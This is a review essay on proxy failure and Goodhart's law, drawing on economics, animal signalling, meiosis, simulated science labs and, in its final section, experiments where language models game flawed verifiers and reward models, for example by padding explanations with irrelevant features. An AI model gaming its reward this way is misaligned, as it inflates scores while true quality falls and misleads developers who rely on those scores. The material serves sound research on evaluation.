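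A second test would not help if teaching and drilling each added two points to it, because any combination of the two tests would still reward both equally. A new measure helps only if it distinguishes actions that the old ones don't. In the earlier example of honest teaching and tricks, four measures protected the school because each trick raised only one of them.

Combining two gameable tests in this way requires knowing how drilling affects each. If a unit of drilling adds 1.5 points to the second test, the same pay rule pays half a unit for it, and the surplus falls to 0.375. Teachers might also find it hard to accept a deduction for good scores on the original test.

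### Keeping agents uncertain

Haig's informal case for unknown criteria has a long history. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they could not tell which part the examiners would choose. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this argument holds.

In Ederer and colleagues' model, the regulator can measure both of an agent's two tasks and wants a balance between them. One task is easier for the agent, and only he knows which. If both tasks pay the same rate, he does only the easier one. Paying more for the first task can persuade an agent who finds that task harder to work on both, but an agent who finds it easier will then do nothing else. They proved that no menu of announced linear contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even if the difference in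 difficulty is tiny.

The alternative is to announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns the higher rate. An agent who dislikes risk can protect himself by doing some of each. If he cared only about his average pay, the toss would have the same effect as paying both tasks equally, and he would again do only the easier one. For example, suppose that effort on the harder task costs 10% more and that only the task that wins the toss earns anything, at a rate of 1:

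| Agent's risk aversion | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

But the regulator has to pay agents for the added risk. Ederer and colleagues show that for any such coin toss, some announced contract does better if the regulator knows which task the agent finds easier, or if the agent finds both equally easy and the errors in the two measures are not perfectly correlated. Some announced contract also does better if the agent is too tolerant of risk for the toss to make him do both tasks, or if the regulator's desire for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for the easier task.

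If the regulator cares enough about balance, the toss beats every menu of announced linear contracts when the agent's preference between tasks is very slight, when he is very averse to risk and the measures contain little noise, or when the noise is very small or almost the same in both measures. A sufficiently complicated announced contract could do even better, but people would struggle to understand it.

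Both tasks in this model are useful, and the regulator can measure both. If two tests each rewarded drilling as much as teaching, tossing a coin between them would leave the teacher drilling as before, and she would still have no reason to build character. A public toss does avoid the favouritism that worried Haig. In another version, the regulator sees the results and then chooses which task to reward. In theory, this works at least as well as the toss, but only because the model leaves out favouritism.

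Hidden criteria can also work on people who don't mind risk, if the regulator can test only part of what matters. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) concluded that whether schools should announce what a test will cover depends on the costs of learning and monitoring.

Suppose a syllabus has ten topics, the test covers two of them, and a pupil gains a reward worth 100 units of effort for each tested topic she knows. If the school announces the topics, she learns those two as long as each takes less than 100 units of effort, and ignores the other eight. If the school keeps them secret, each topic has a one in five chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 20 units on average. A pupil will then learn all ten topics if each takes 10 units of effort, but none if each takes 50.

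Keeping the test's content secret therefore means that pupils who find learning hard learn less. Lazear advises concentrating incentives where action takes more effort, by telling these pupils exactly what the test requires, and using vaguer standards for more able pupils. A school with both kinds of pupil has to choose whether to announce what the test covers. In this example, secrecy raises the average number of topics learned if more than 20% of pupils are quick learners, but the slow learners then learn none of the topics they would have learned for an announced test.

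Police face a similar choice when they cannot watch every road. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional bursts of heavy enforcement can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime. If drivers slow down only when the chance of being stopped is at least 10%, and the police can manage 5% on average, spreading patrols evenly deters nobody. Concentrating patrols on half the days raises the chance to 10% on those days, which deters speeding then if drivers know which days they are. Field experiments have tested whether unpredictable inspections work better in practice.

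### Giving a measure less weight

A regulator can also keep its rule public but make it less sensitive to the measure. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommend this when agents differ in their ability to game it. A search engine, for instance, is meant to rank websites by relevance, but some owners are much better than others at raising their scores artificially.

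In their model, each agent has a natural score, which is what the regulator wants to know, and a gaming ability. The observed score is the natural score plus an amount of gaming proportional to this ability and to the weight the regulator puts on the score. If everyone had the same ability, gaming would raise all scores equally and the regulator could subtract the increase. When abilities differ, a high observed score may come from either a high natural score or a high gaming ability.

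Suppose that natural scores and gaming abilities vary equally and have no correlation. Before anyone starts gaming, the best weight is 1. Once the regulator uses that weight, half the variation in scores comes from gaming, and fitting the rule to the new data gives a weight of 0.5. Agents then game less, so the next fit gives 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. This is a proxy treadmill, but with gaming ability fixed it comes to rest, at a weight of about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that the regulator can do better with 0.59. The errors below assume that the rule already corrects for the average amount of gaming:

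| Weight on the score | How the regulator chooses it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 1 | Ignores gaming | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Refits until the weight settles | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Anticipates the response | 0.29 |

At 0.68 the rule makes the best use of the scores it receives, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm at first, but it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. The lower weight is hard to maintain. At 0.59, the data would justify raising the weight to 0.74, and a regulator that raised it would start the cycle again. A single bank among many may be unable to keep the weight low, because competitors that made full use of credit scores would have an advantage over it. Frankel and Kartik suggest that governments might improve outcomes in such markets.

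In this example, accounting for gaming at all brings most of the improvement, and deliberately underweighting the score removes only about 9% of the remaining error. Underweighting can matter much more when the worst candidates are the best at gaming. For example, sellers who cut corners on quality may also be the most willing to buy fake reviews. In an extreme case, refitting ends with a rule that is hardly better than ignoring the score, while the best weight gives almost perfect accuracy.

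The advice can reverse if the regulator values the ability to game the measure. A college may want students who are good at preparing for tests, because they will have to pass more of them. Frankel and Kartik find that valuing this ability slightly does not change their conclusion, but valuing it strongly can make it best to put more weight on the score.

### Fitting rules that expect gaming

Charles Goodhart, after whom the law is named, helped develop a way to correct for gaming in advance. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who wants to publish a formula that will apply to people with a reason to game it, but whose data come from people who had no such reason.

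Suppose a lender's formula adds 2 points for each unit of some behaviour, and faking *a* units costs a borrower 2*a*². Each borrower fakes half a unit, which adds 1 point to her score. Since every score rises by the same amount, the lender can subtract 1 point from each, and the predictions are as accurate as they were without faking. If the cost depends instead on the percentage by which people inflate their true figures, those with larger figures fake more. The lender then has to lower the points per unit, which fall from 2 to about 1.46 in a comparable example.

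The general method is to calculate how the people in the old data would have responded to each candidate formula, then choose the one that predicts best after that response.

The predictions are now right, but the faking is still wasteful. Each borrower in the first example spends 0.5 on faking and gains nothing, since the lender has already allowed for it. She would lose by stopping on her own, because the lender would still subtract the point. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will put larger weights on people's behaviour than a planner who also counts the costs to those people.

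Averaging different formulas reduces this waste. Suppose two equally accurate formulas each reward a different behaviour at 2 points per unit. Their average gives 1 point per unit of each behaviour. A borrower then fakes a quarter of a unit of each, at a total cost of 0.25 instead of 0.5. When two formulas would cause equal costs on their own, averaging them can save at most half, and only if they use entirely different behaviours. Using several measures can therefore reduce waste even though the lender still combines them into a single number. The saving depends on faking becoming steadily more expensive as the borrower does more of it, so that two small fakes cost less than a large one.

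Ignoring gaming can make predictions far less accurate. In a simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an ordinary statistical formula had an average squared error of 0.27 before people responded to it and 3,961 afterwards. A better fit would not have helped much, because even a formula with exactly the true coefficients had an error of 3,745. These figures depend on how difficult the simulation made manipulation, and another simulation in the paper showed that manipulation can make predictions more accurate. This can happen when the people the regulator is looking for find it easiest to raise their scores. Frankel and Kartik note that, in the standard economic theory of signalling, such differences in difficulty can let the regulator identify everyone correctly despite the manipulation.

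### What the regulator has to know

The models assume that the regulator knows a lot about gaming. To correct a formula in advance, Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician must know how much each kind of manipulation costs and have unmanipulated data. A lender that has published its criteria for decades may have no such data. Frankel and Kartik's regulator must know how much gaming ability varies and whether it goes with good or bad natural scores. The coin toss requires less precise knowledge. If the regulator is slightly wrong about how much harder one task is than another, the toss works only a little worse, while a menu of announced contracts can lose much of its value.

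These models also describe an equilibrium, in which each side has correctly worked out how the other will respond. This suits agents whose options change slowly, such as drivers deciding how fast to go. It is less suitable for agents who keep finding new tricks, because a rule that is the best response to every known trick can still fail when somebody discovers another.

Suppose the teacher from the earlier example finds a new trick that adds three points to the test score per unit of effort and nothing to the goal. The pay rate of 0.5, which used to give a surplus of 0.25, now gives −0.875. The best rate falls to about 0.09 and the best surplus to about 0.05, but the school won't know that the best rate has changed until it finds out about the trick.

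Gaming can also become easier even if agents find no new way to do it. If agents in Frankel and Kartik's example become twice as responsive to the rule, the error at a weight of 0.68 rises from 0.32 to 0.97, which is barely better than ignoring the score. At a weight of 0.59, it rises only to 0.65. A regulator that expects surprises therefore has a further reason to set the weight low, probably lower than the equilibrium analysis suggests. The regulator may stay close to a moving equilibrium if it can refit its rule faster than agents improve, but if agents are faster, the system never reaches equilibrium.

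Some economic theory deals with a regulator that knows only some of the actions an agent can take. Ederer and colleagues cite a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that if such a regulator judges contracts by their worst case, the best contract gives the agent a fixed share of the output. Suppose the agent's share is 20% and he has a known way of producing 100 at a personal cost of 5, which leaves him with 15. He will switch to an unknown action only if it also leaves him with at least 15, so it must produce at least 75, of which the regulator keeps at least 60.

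The regulator doesn't need a list of tricks for this guarantee to hold, but the output must be what the regulator wants. A teacher paid a fixed sum for each test point will also switch only to actions that keep her score reasonably high, but she can do that with the new trick and teach her students nothing.

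## Animal signals and evolutionary simulations

Biologists have described many signals that seem to have become less accurate because selection acted on them, even though peacocks and embryos do not work out a best response the way agents in economic models do.

### Gamed signals

Many female birds and fish prefer males with red, orange or yellow colouring. Biologists often regard this colouring as an honest signal, one that conveys accurate information, because its carotenoid pigments reflect how well a male's metabolism works. But John and colleagues describe two ways of producing the colour without more carotenoids. Some male fish make a different red pigment that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter. McCoy, Shultz and colleagues, in *The Corruption of Honest Signals*, also report deceptive elements in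 carotenoid-coloured birds. These findings show that males can bypass the link between colour and metabolism, but redder males may still be healthier on average.

Comparing related species gives better evidence of change. Female long-tailed dance flies compete for males, who bring them food and prefer females with swollen abdomens, which are normally a sign of developing eggs. Just before joining the mating swarm, the females swallow air and inflate pouches on their abdomens. McCoy and Haig, in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (2020), note that abdomen size does reflect egg development in a related species without pouches. The signal was therefore probably accurate before the pouches evolved, although a living relative is only a rough guide to an ancestor.

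Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats. One researcher saw 18 newborn Virginia opossums reach the pouch and compete for 13 teats. Northern quolls have eight teats and up to 17 newborns, and in one case all the newborns that failed to get a teat had disappeared within 12 hours. John and colleagues treat speed in reaching a teat as the mother's proxy for offspring quality, and argue that newborns overinvest in strong forearms to win the race. Nonacs objects that a newborn female may later be a mother herself, so selection should find the best balance between winning the race and surviving to reproduce.

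Suppose all 18 opossums are equally strong, so that each has a 72% chance of getting a teat. Stronger forearms raise this chance to 95% for the first newborn that has them, but reduce its later survival by 10%. Its overall chance of survival rises to about 86%, so the trait spreads. Once every newborn has strong forearms, each again has a 72% chance of getting a teat, and its overall chance of survival is only 65%. Nonacs is right that selection will not favour forearms that do an individual more harm than good, but the population can still end up worse off. John and colleagues give no measurements of the harm the forearms do, so the example shows only that this could happen.

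### Hormones in early pregnancy

The most detailed case concerns human embryos. At least 22% of them, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception. McCoy and Haig argue that a mother's body tests embryos early and ends weak pregnancies before they use many resources.

An early pregnancy needs the hormone progesterone. The mother's ovary produces it in response to luteinizing hormone (LH) from her pituitary gland, so her body could end a pregnancy by withdrawing LH. But the embryos of monkeys, apes and humans make their own version of LH, called chorionic gonadotropin (CG), which sustains progesterone production. Horses independently evolved a similar hormone. McCoy and Haig conjecture that CG began as a forgery of the mother's LH that let embryos bypass whatever test existed before.

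The forged signal then became a test of the embryo's health. Making a lot of CG takes a reasonably healthy embryo, and mothers' bodies came to require more of the hormone to continue a pregnancy. This favoured embryos that could raise their CG level without being healthier. Humans have six copies of the gene for one part of CG, and rhesus macaques have three. CG also lasts much longer in the blood than LH, with a half-life of 11 to 462 hours compared with 21 to 25 minutes. At a constant rate of production, a hormone's level eventually settles in proportion to its half-life, so this change alone would raise the level at least 26-fold.

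Researchers have measured the gene copies and half-lives, but the sequence of moves and countermoves is a reconstruction. Keegan and Patten (2022), in *Selfish evolution of placental hormones*, suggest another explanation, in which a stretch of DNA could both reduce a hormone in the mother and replace it in any embryo that inherits the same DNA. If a mother carries one copy, half her embryos inherit it. If the other half miscarry, all her surviving children carry it. The DNA can then spread if she replaces enough of the lost pregnancies, even if the embryos that die are as healthy as those that survive. On this account, the hormone's evolution may have had little to do with testing embryo quality.

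### What keeps a signal accurate

Index signals are hard to game because they are directly and physically linked to the quality they indicate. A larger animal can leave a scent mark higher up, but a smaller one can gain height by changing its posture. Dwarf mongooses typically do a handstand to leave their marks, and undersized males mark higher than their size would predict. McCoy and Haig point out that once every male does handstands, height again indicates size. A physical link protects a signal only if agents can't produce the signal another way, or if they all use the other way equally.

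The other main explanation is the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. It holds that a wasteful signal can be reliable because a signal of a given size harms fitter animals less. Suppose each unit of tail length brings a peacock one unit of mating success, and a tail of length *t* reduces the survival of a male of quality *q* by *t*²/(2*q*). His best tail length is then *q*, so a peahen can judge his quality by the length of his tail.

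| Change in cost | Tail of a male of quality 2 | Tail of a male of quality 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Halved for both males | 4 | 8 |
| Halved only for the weaker male | 4 | 4 |

If the burden of a long tail decreases equally for both males, their tails grow but still rank them correctly. If it decreases only for the weaker male, tail length stops distinguishing the two. The signal in this example depends on how the burden differs between good and bad males. If it were the same for every male, a peahen could learn nothing from even an extremely wasteful tail.

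Biologists disagree about how widely the handicap principle applies. John and colleagues report that many treat it as established, while critics call it erroneous. Its supporters expect natural selection to remove unreliable signals because females that are easily fooled leave fewer healthy offspring. An older view, dating back to Darwin, is that a trait can persist simply because females find it attractive. The two sides often make different assumptions about which parts of the system have already reached equilibrium.

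Many studies have found that males' displays correlate with their quality, as McCoy and Haig acknowledge, but there are also known cases of deception. They suggest that much deception may go unnoticed because selection favours deception that is hard to detect. This is plausible, but if it is true, a lack of observed deception is only weak evidence against their view. They note that most known cases of deception come from small animals that are easy to observe and test, so surveys of other species would be informative.

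A signal can also remain useful when many animals fake it. Many harmless prey species have the warning colours of poisonous ones, and predators still avoid both. If a predator gains 1 unit from eating a harmless animal and loses 20 from eating a poisonous one, avoiding the colours is better for the predator as long as more than about 5% of the animals with them are poisonous. A proxy that is wrong nine times out of ten can therefore be worth using if the mistakes it prevents are serious enough.

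### How fast each side changes

Earlier models found that costly signals could remain reliable indefinitely, whereas John and colleagues suggest that agents may eventually game even these. Harris (2024), in *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, explains the disagreement by comparing how fast three quantities change:

- *p*, the strength of the receiver's preference for the signal, such as the peahen's preference for long tails
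- *s*, the sender's investment in the signal, such as the size of the tail
- *m*, the marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing a little more of the signal

Harris writes the rates of change as Δp, Δs and Δm. In a school system, p, s and m would correspond to the weight officials give to test scores, the effort teachers put into raising them, and the difficulty of gaining one more point.

| Ordering | Expected result |
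|---|---|
| Preference changes much faster than investment, and investment much faster than cost (Δp ≫ Δs ≫ Δm) | Costly signals can stay reliable, and receivers soon ignore signals that inflate |
| Cost changes faster than investment (Δm > Δs) | Even costly signals eventually inflate, which produces a treadmill |
| Cost changes faster than investment, but investment hardly changes at all | The signal can stay stable |
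| Preference changes slowly compared with investment | The treadmill slows down, but inflated signals persist for longer |

The handicap principle belongs in the first row because its models hold fixed the fitness that an animal loses by signalling. They leave out the possibility that animals will evolve ways to produce the same signal with a smaller loss. The models and their critics can both be right, because their assumptions differ about whether such ways will evolve.

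As an exception to the first row, a treadmill can still occur if receivers misperceive the signal. The last row also matters for regulators. Revising a measure quickly limits how long agents can profit from an old trick, but it also speeds up the treadmill if new tricks keep appearing, while a slow revision leaves a bad measure in place.

The framework also separates two reasons an index signal might work: producing more of it always remains costly, or senders can't change its level at all. To establish the second, a researcher would have to show that whatever fixes the level has nothing to do with cost.

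Harris sorts existing models and does not present a complete new one. Applying the framework to a real case would require measuring all three rates on a common scale, such as percentage change per generation. Tail lengths are fairly easy to measure, but the rate at which agents will discover tricks that take less effort is hard to predict.

### The proxy treadmill

McCoy and Haig coined the term "proxy treadmill" for this arms race, and John and colleagues list three results of it. Instability means the system never settles for long. Escalation means agents produce more of the same proxy and the regulator demands more. Elaboration means the regulator modifies the proxy or adds new ones, so the system becomes more complicated.

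Feather colour gives a simple example of escalation. Suppose some males evolve a feather structure that makes them look 25% redder. A male of quality 80 with the structure then scores 100 for redness and beats a male of quality 95 without it. Once both have it, they score 100 and about 119, and the better male wins again. Females can keep choosing well by raising their standard by 25%. They choose badly mainly while the structure is still spreading, but the problem recurs whenever males evolve another way to exaggerate their colour.

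Females could instead add a test, such as a vigorous dance, but they can't easily drop the old one. A female who ignores colour while the others still care about it will tend to have dull sons who attract few mates. McCoy and Haig call a preference that survives this way "aesthetic residue". They compare it to what happened when Princeton University began trying to halt grade inflation in 2004. No similar university followed, critics warned that low grades would hurt students applying for jobs, and Princeton gave up in 2014.

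Adding measures can therefore make the treadmill consume more resources. Suppose satisfying each test takes 10% of a male's resources, and females add a new test whenever the last one stops being informative. After five rounds, half his resources go into display, although only the newest test is still informative. Each new test also becomes a new target for selection. The same could happen to schools if a government added new targets but kept every old one for fear of seeming to lower its standards.

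Using several measures at once can make gaming harder. McCoy and Haig note that a courtship display is harder to fake if it combines, for example, singing, drumming and moving the whole body. They predict that females will rely on several independent signals where the stakes are especially high. Multiple measures offer protection when they still work and are hard to satisfy together without real quality, but measures that a regulator adds one at a time, after each failure, may offer only temporary relief.

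A treadmill can also make a signal informative even if it began as deception. Larval sea lampreys release a chemical that guides migrating adults, and males evolved to release it too, attracting females. Only large males in good condition can produce a lot of it, so females could then use it to judge males. Production in males' livers rose by up to 8,000-fold. Small males now have disproportionately large livers, which may be the start of another round of gaming.

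### Selection on the regulator

Regulators may also be subject to selection. John and colleagues give the example of a company that wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue. The department judges its staff by the number of telephone calls they make, so staff keep their calls short. If 100 long calls produce ten sales and 200 short ones produce six, the proxy doubles while revenue falls. A company that lets this continue may go bankrupt, which gives managers a reason to correct the measure. John and colleagues call this a "proxy cascade", in which a constraint at the top limits failure at every level below.

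Bartlett, another commentator, objects that selection can only eliminate. It can remove companies with bad measures and favour those that already have good ones, but it cannot produce the good measures. John and colleagues reply that this does not contradict their claim, because a company that loses money for too long will go bankrupt and a peacock whose tail grows too large will die, whatever produced the measure or the tail.

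Bankruptcy limits how bad a surviving company's measures can be, but it doesn't create better ones. If every company in an industry judges its sales staff by the number of calls they make, the market has no better practice to select. Customers may keep buying from all of them, and the measure can survive for decades.

The limit can also be loose. A company with a 20% profit margin could lose almost a fifth of its revenue to bad targets and still make money. John and colleagues call such weak selection "slack", and expect proxy failure to persist where regulators face few constraints, as in some public institutions. They illustrate what happens without a market with the story of a Soviet factory that made millions of useless nails when officials rewarded quantity, and one enormous nail when they rewarded weight. They acknowledge that the story is apocryphal, so it is not evidence that market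 economies have less proxy failure.

Selection at the top also enforces only the top-level proxy. In a market that proxy is profit, which can diverge from people's welfare. Suppose a factory earns a profit of 10 from a product but causes 15 of pollution damage to its neighbours. Market selection will favour the factory over a cleaner competitor that earns 5. A tax of 15 on the pollution would leave the factory with a loss of 5 and bring profit closer to welfare, but a government would first have to measure the damage. Likewise, competition between companies that sell addictive products may make their internal targets serve profit better and so leave their customers worse off.

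Natural selection has the same limitation. It can stop tails from growing so long that peacocks die before mating, but it does not shorten tails to the length that would be best for the population. If a species goes extinct because of its ornaments, selection has removed the failure without helping any of the birds.

### Fair meiosis

For genes, the regulator relies on chance. Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass on one through meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Each copy normally has a 50% chance of being passed on. A gene that can't change these odds can become more common only by helping its carriers, or their relatives, reproduce.

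*Meiosis solved the problem of gerrymandering* (Ågren, Haig and McCoy, 2022) compares meiosis to a proposed remedy for gerrymandering, in which politicians draw voting districts that favour their own side. Randomizing algorithms would redraw the boundaries frequently, as meiosis reshuffles genes in every generation. The paper also draws a parallel with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people would choose fair rules if they didn't know their own position under them.

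In meiosis, chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene the offspring receives, and a gene normally cannot affect its chance of being the copy chosen. This differs from drawing one measure at random from several, which an agent who cares only about average pay can still game.

Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission even if they harm the organism. Suppose a rare gene reaches 70% of its carriers' offspring instead of 50%, but reduces the number of offspring by 20%. For every offspring a carrier would normally have, the gene is passed to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 offspring, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary gene, so it spreads despite the harm. At 70% transmission, it would initially spread unless it reduced the number of offspring by more than about 29%.

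Such genes can gain an advantage in female meiosis because only one of its products becomes an egg. The rest goes into small cells with no further function, so a gene copy gains if it tends to end up on the egg's side (Searle and de Villena 2022, *The evolutionary significance of meiotic drive*). Centromeres, the parts of chromosomes that help to separate them during cell division, can gain in this way (Hurst 2022, *Selfish centromeres and the wastefulness of human reproduction*). Errors in the same division account for many of the human embryos that die with too many or too few chromosomes. Other selfish elements poison competing sperm or eggs (Malik 2022, *Driving lessons*).

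Many selfish genetic elements need at least two parts that stay together, such as a poison and an antidote. During meiosis, paired chromosomes exchange segments, which can separate the two parts and leave the poison to destroy the cells that carry it. Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, showed that selection can favour genes that increase this exchange, because separating the parts reduces the harm to the organism. The comparison with meiosis suggests that a regulator using a lottery needs to keep protecting the draw as agents find new ways to influence it.

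### Simulated laboratories

Computer simulations can follow this kind of selection over many generations. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that competed by publishing. The simulation included no cheating or planning. A tenth of the hypotheses the labs tested were true, and only positive results from new studies earned a publication. More careful labs made fewer errors but completed fewer studies. In each round, one of the older labs closed, and a new lab copied, with small changes, the methods of the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs.

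The labs started with a 5% chance of a false positive, meaning a positive result for a false hypothesis. When effort could evolve, it fell to the minimum that the model allowed. The model's equations imply the following output for a single lab:

| Over 1,000 rounds | Effort at the start | Minimum effort |
|---|---|---|
| New studies | 625 | 1,000 |
| True findings published | 50 | 80 |
| False findings published | 28 | 600 |
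| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much, which is why others copy it. It also publishes more true findings, so whether the proxy has failed depends on the goal. Someone who could easily check every finding might prefer the careless lab, but someone who has to rely on the published literature would be much worse off with it.

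In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and the original lab's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a publication. The penalty hurt careless labs on average, but selection picked the top scorers, so other labs copied the careless labs that were lucky enough to avoid a failed replication.

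The simulation shows that competition and copying are enough to make methods worse, even without dishonesty. It can't show that this happened in real science, or how quickly it would happen. The result depends on assumptions, including that careful work always reduces output and that new labs inherit their methods from prolific ones. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed about 60 years of behavioural research and found that studies' average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement. This flat trend is consistent with pressure against better methods, but the simulation produced a decline.

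Oliver Braganza's *Proxyeconomics* (2022) added motivation to this kind of model. Its agents inherit practices that serve the proxy and the goal to different degrees, but they choose how hard to work and are motivated partly by serving the goal itself. Competition pushes practices toward the proxy, but this intrinsic motivation can stop the drift before the goal is lost completely. Suppose drilling raises a class's scores by 1 point an hour and good teaching raises them by 0.8. A teacher who finds good teaching rewarding enough to work 50 hours will match a colleague who drills for 40. Higher stakes could upset this balance by making the colleague work longer too. Intrinsic motivation may therefore limit the drift, but measuring how much would require studying real teachers.

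In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) used a related model to test remedies. Awarding grants purely at random meant that publishing more no longer brought more funding, but it did little to stop methods from deteriorating, because labs that published more still had more successors. A modified lottery open only to labs that met a standard of methodological rigour was effective at reducing false discoveries. It worked better still when journals published more negative results and peer reviewers caught more errors. Without funding that rewarded rigour, those two reforms made the published literature more accurate but were less likely to improve the labs' methods.

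The modified lottery works because labs gain nothing from exceeding the standard, and because the standard is relevant to the goal. In the model, funders could apply the standard to a lab's actual false-positive rate. Real funders would have to judge rigour from proposals and past papers, which would favour labs that were good at appearing rigorous over labs that were only careful.

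## Experiments with machine learning systems

The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation could change only in ways that the programmers had written into it. A machine learning system can find ways to raise its score that nobody anticipated. The experimenter controls almost everything else, and can set selection strength exactly, by taking the highest-scoring of 10 answers or of 10,000, or train the same system again under a different proxy. In some experiments, the experimenter also knows the true goal, which officials and managers rarely do.

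Most of the experiments described here use language models. The proxy may be a reward model, usually fitted to people's comparisons of answers. It may also be a verifier, which checks answers automatically, or a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to grade answers. Developers use the scores to train a model or to choose among its answers.

### Which errors do harm

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small language model on a task simple enough for a computer to calculate the true goal. The model had to explain why a security policy allows or blocks an action. Each policy uses ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the computer can work out exactly which ones decide each case. A perfect explanation cites those features and no others.

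The model's explanations scored 0.73 out of 1 before this training. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained it on the exact measure and on several flawed versions:

| What the reward registers | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exactly which features decided the case | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| The deciding features, but with some similar ones lumped together | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.71 |
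| Whether the explanation cites the deciding features, ignoring extra ones | 0.69 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.67 |

The last two rewards do not penalize citing irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when three had determined the result. The two proxies ended at 0.97 and 0.94, so anyone who saw only those scores would have thought training had gone very well.

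Rewarding the model only for reaching the right decision failed for a different reason. Almost every answer earned the full reward from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from. This is open failure, because the measure was uninformative before any selection took place.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes before training. They calculated how often each flawed measure gave the higher score to the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. This error rate was 50% for the measure that checked only the decision, 21% for the one at the bottom of the table and 3% for the one that lumped features together. They also checked whether a measure tended to score explanations too high, which made padding more likely, and ran a short pilot to see how often the reward reached its maximum. In ten repetitions with other models and settings,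 the measure at the bottom of the table always left the true score lower than exact rewards did, clearly in seven, but the size of the loss did not replicate. A regulator without an exact measure could estimate the error rate by having experts judge a sample of pairs of explanations.

The direction of the errors may also explain a disagreement among researchers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two groups of findings on automatic verifiers. In the first, training tolerates mistakes well, and noise of up to 20% leaves the final result within one point of clean training. In the second, training amplifies gaming, and systematic errors can slow learning, halt it or make it collapse. Both can be true because random mistakes favour no particular behaviour and mostly average out over many answers, while a verifier that always gives too much credit for the same thing lets the model reliably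 increase its reward by doing that thing.

### How true quality rises and falls

The best-known measurements of this kind, a few years older, come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Leo Gao and colleagues. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. As they selected more strongly for each proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call this pattern overoptimization.

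When the regulator picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the gain in the gold score follows the formula

*R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).*

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, *α* sets the initial gain and *β* determines how quickly the gain fades. True quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, for example, the results are:

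| Answers compared | Distance *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

With these values, comparing 22,000 answers is hardly better than comparing six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log *d* replacing the second *d* in the formula.

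Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. The size of the language model under selection mattered less. A model with five times as many parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is some evidence against Moldoveanu's view that more capable agents will game a measure more, but the experiment covered only two model sizes.

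A good initial correlation between the proxy and the true reward does little to prevent gaming. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured this correlation in four simulated environments and found gaming even where it was clearly positive and remained high after training.

Removing the reward model does not solve the problem either. Some newer methods simplify the process by training the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality under these methods, as judged by the language model GPT-4, followed the same curve as under reinforcement learning. Correcting for a bias toward long answers did not prevent the fall in quality. These methods still rely on the imperfect comparisons that caused the errors.

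### Judges that make the same mistakes

If one reward model has exploitable errors, a regulator might use several, but this helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the arithmetic. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

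*J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)*

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

A regulator can't find errors that all the judges share by looking for disagreement among them. If every judge scores long answers two points too high, the judges still agree, and their scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish these two cases, so the regulator needs some outside check on quality.

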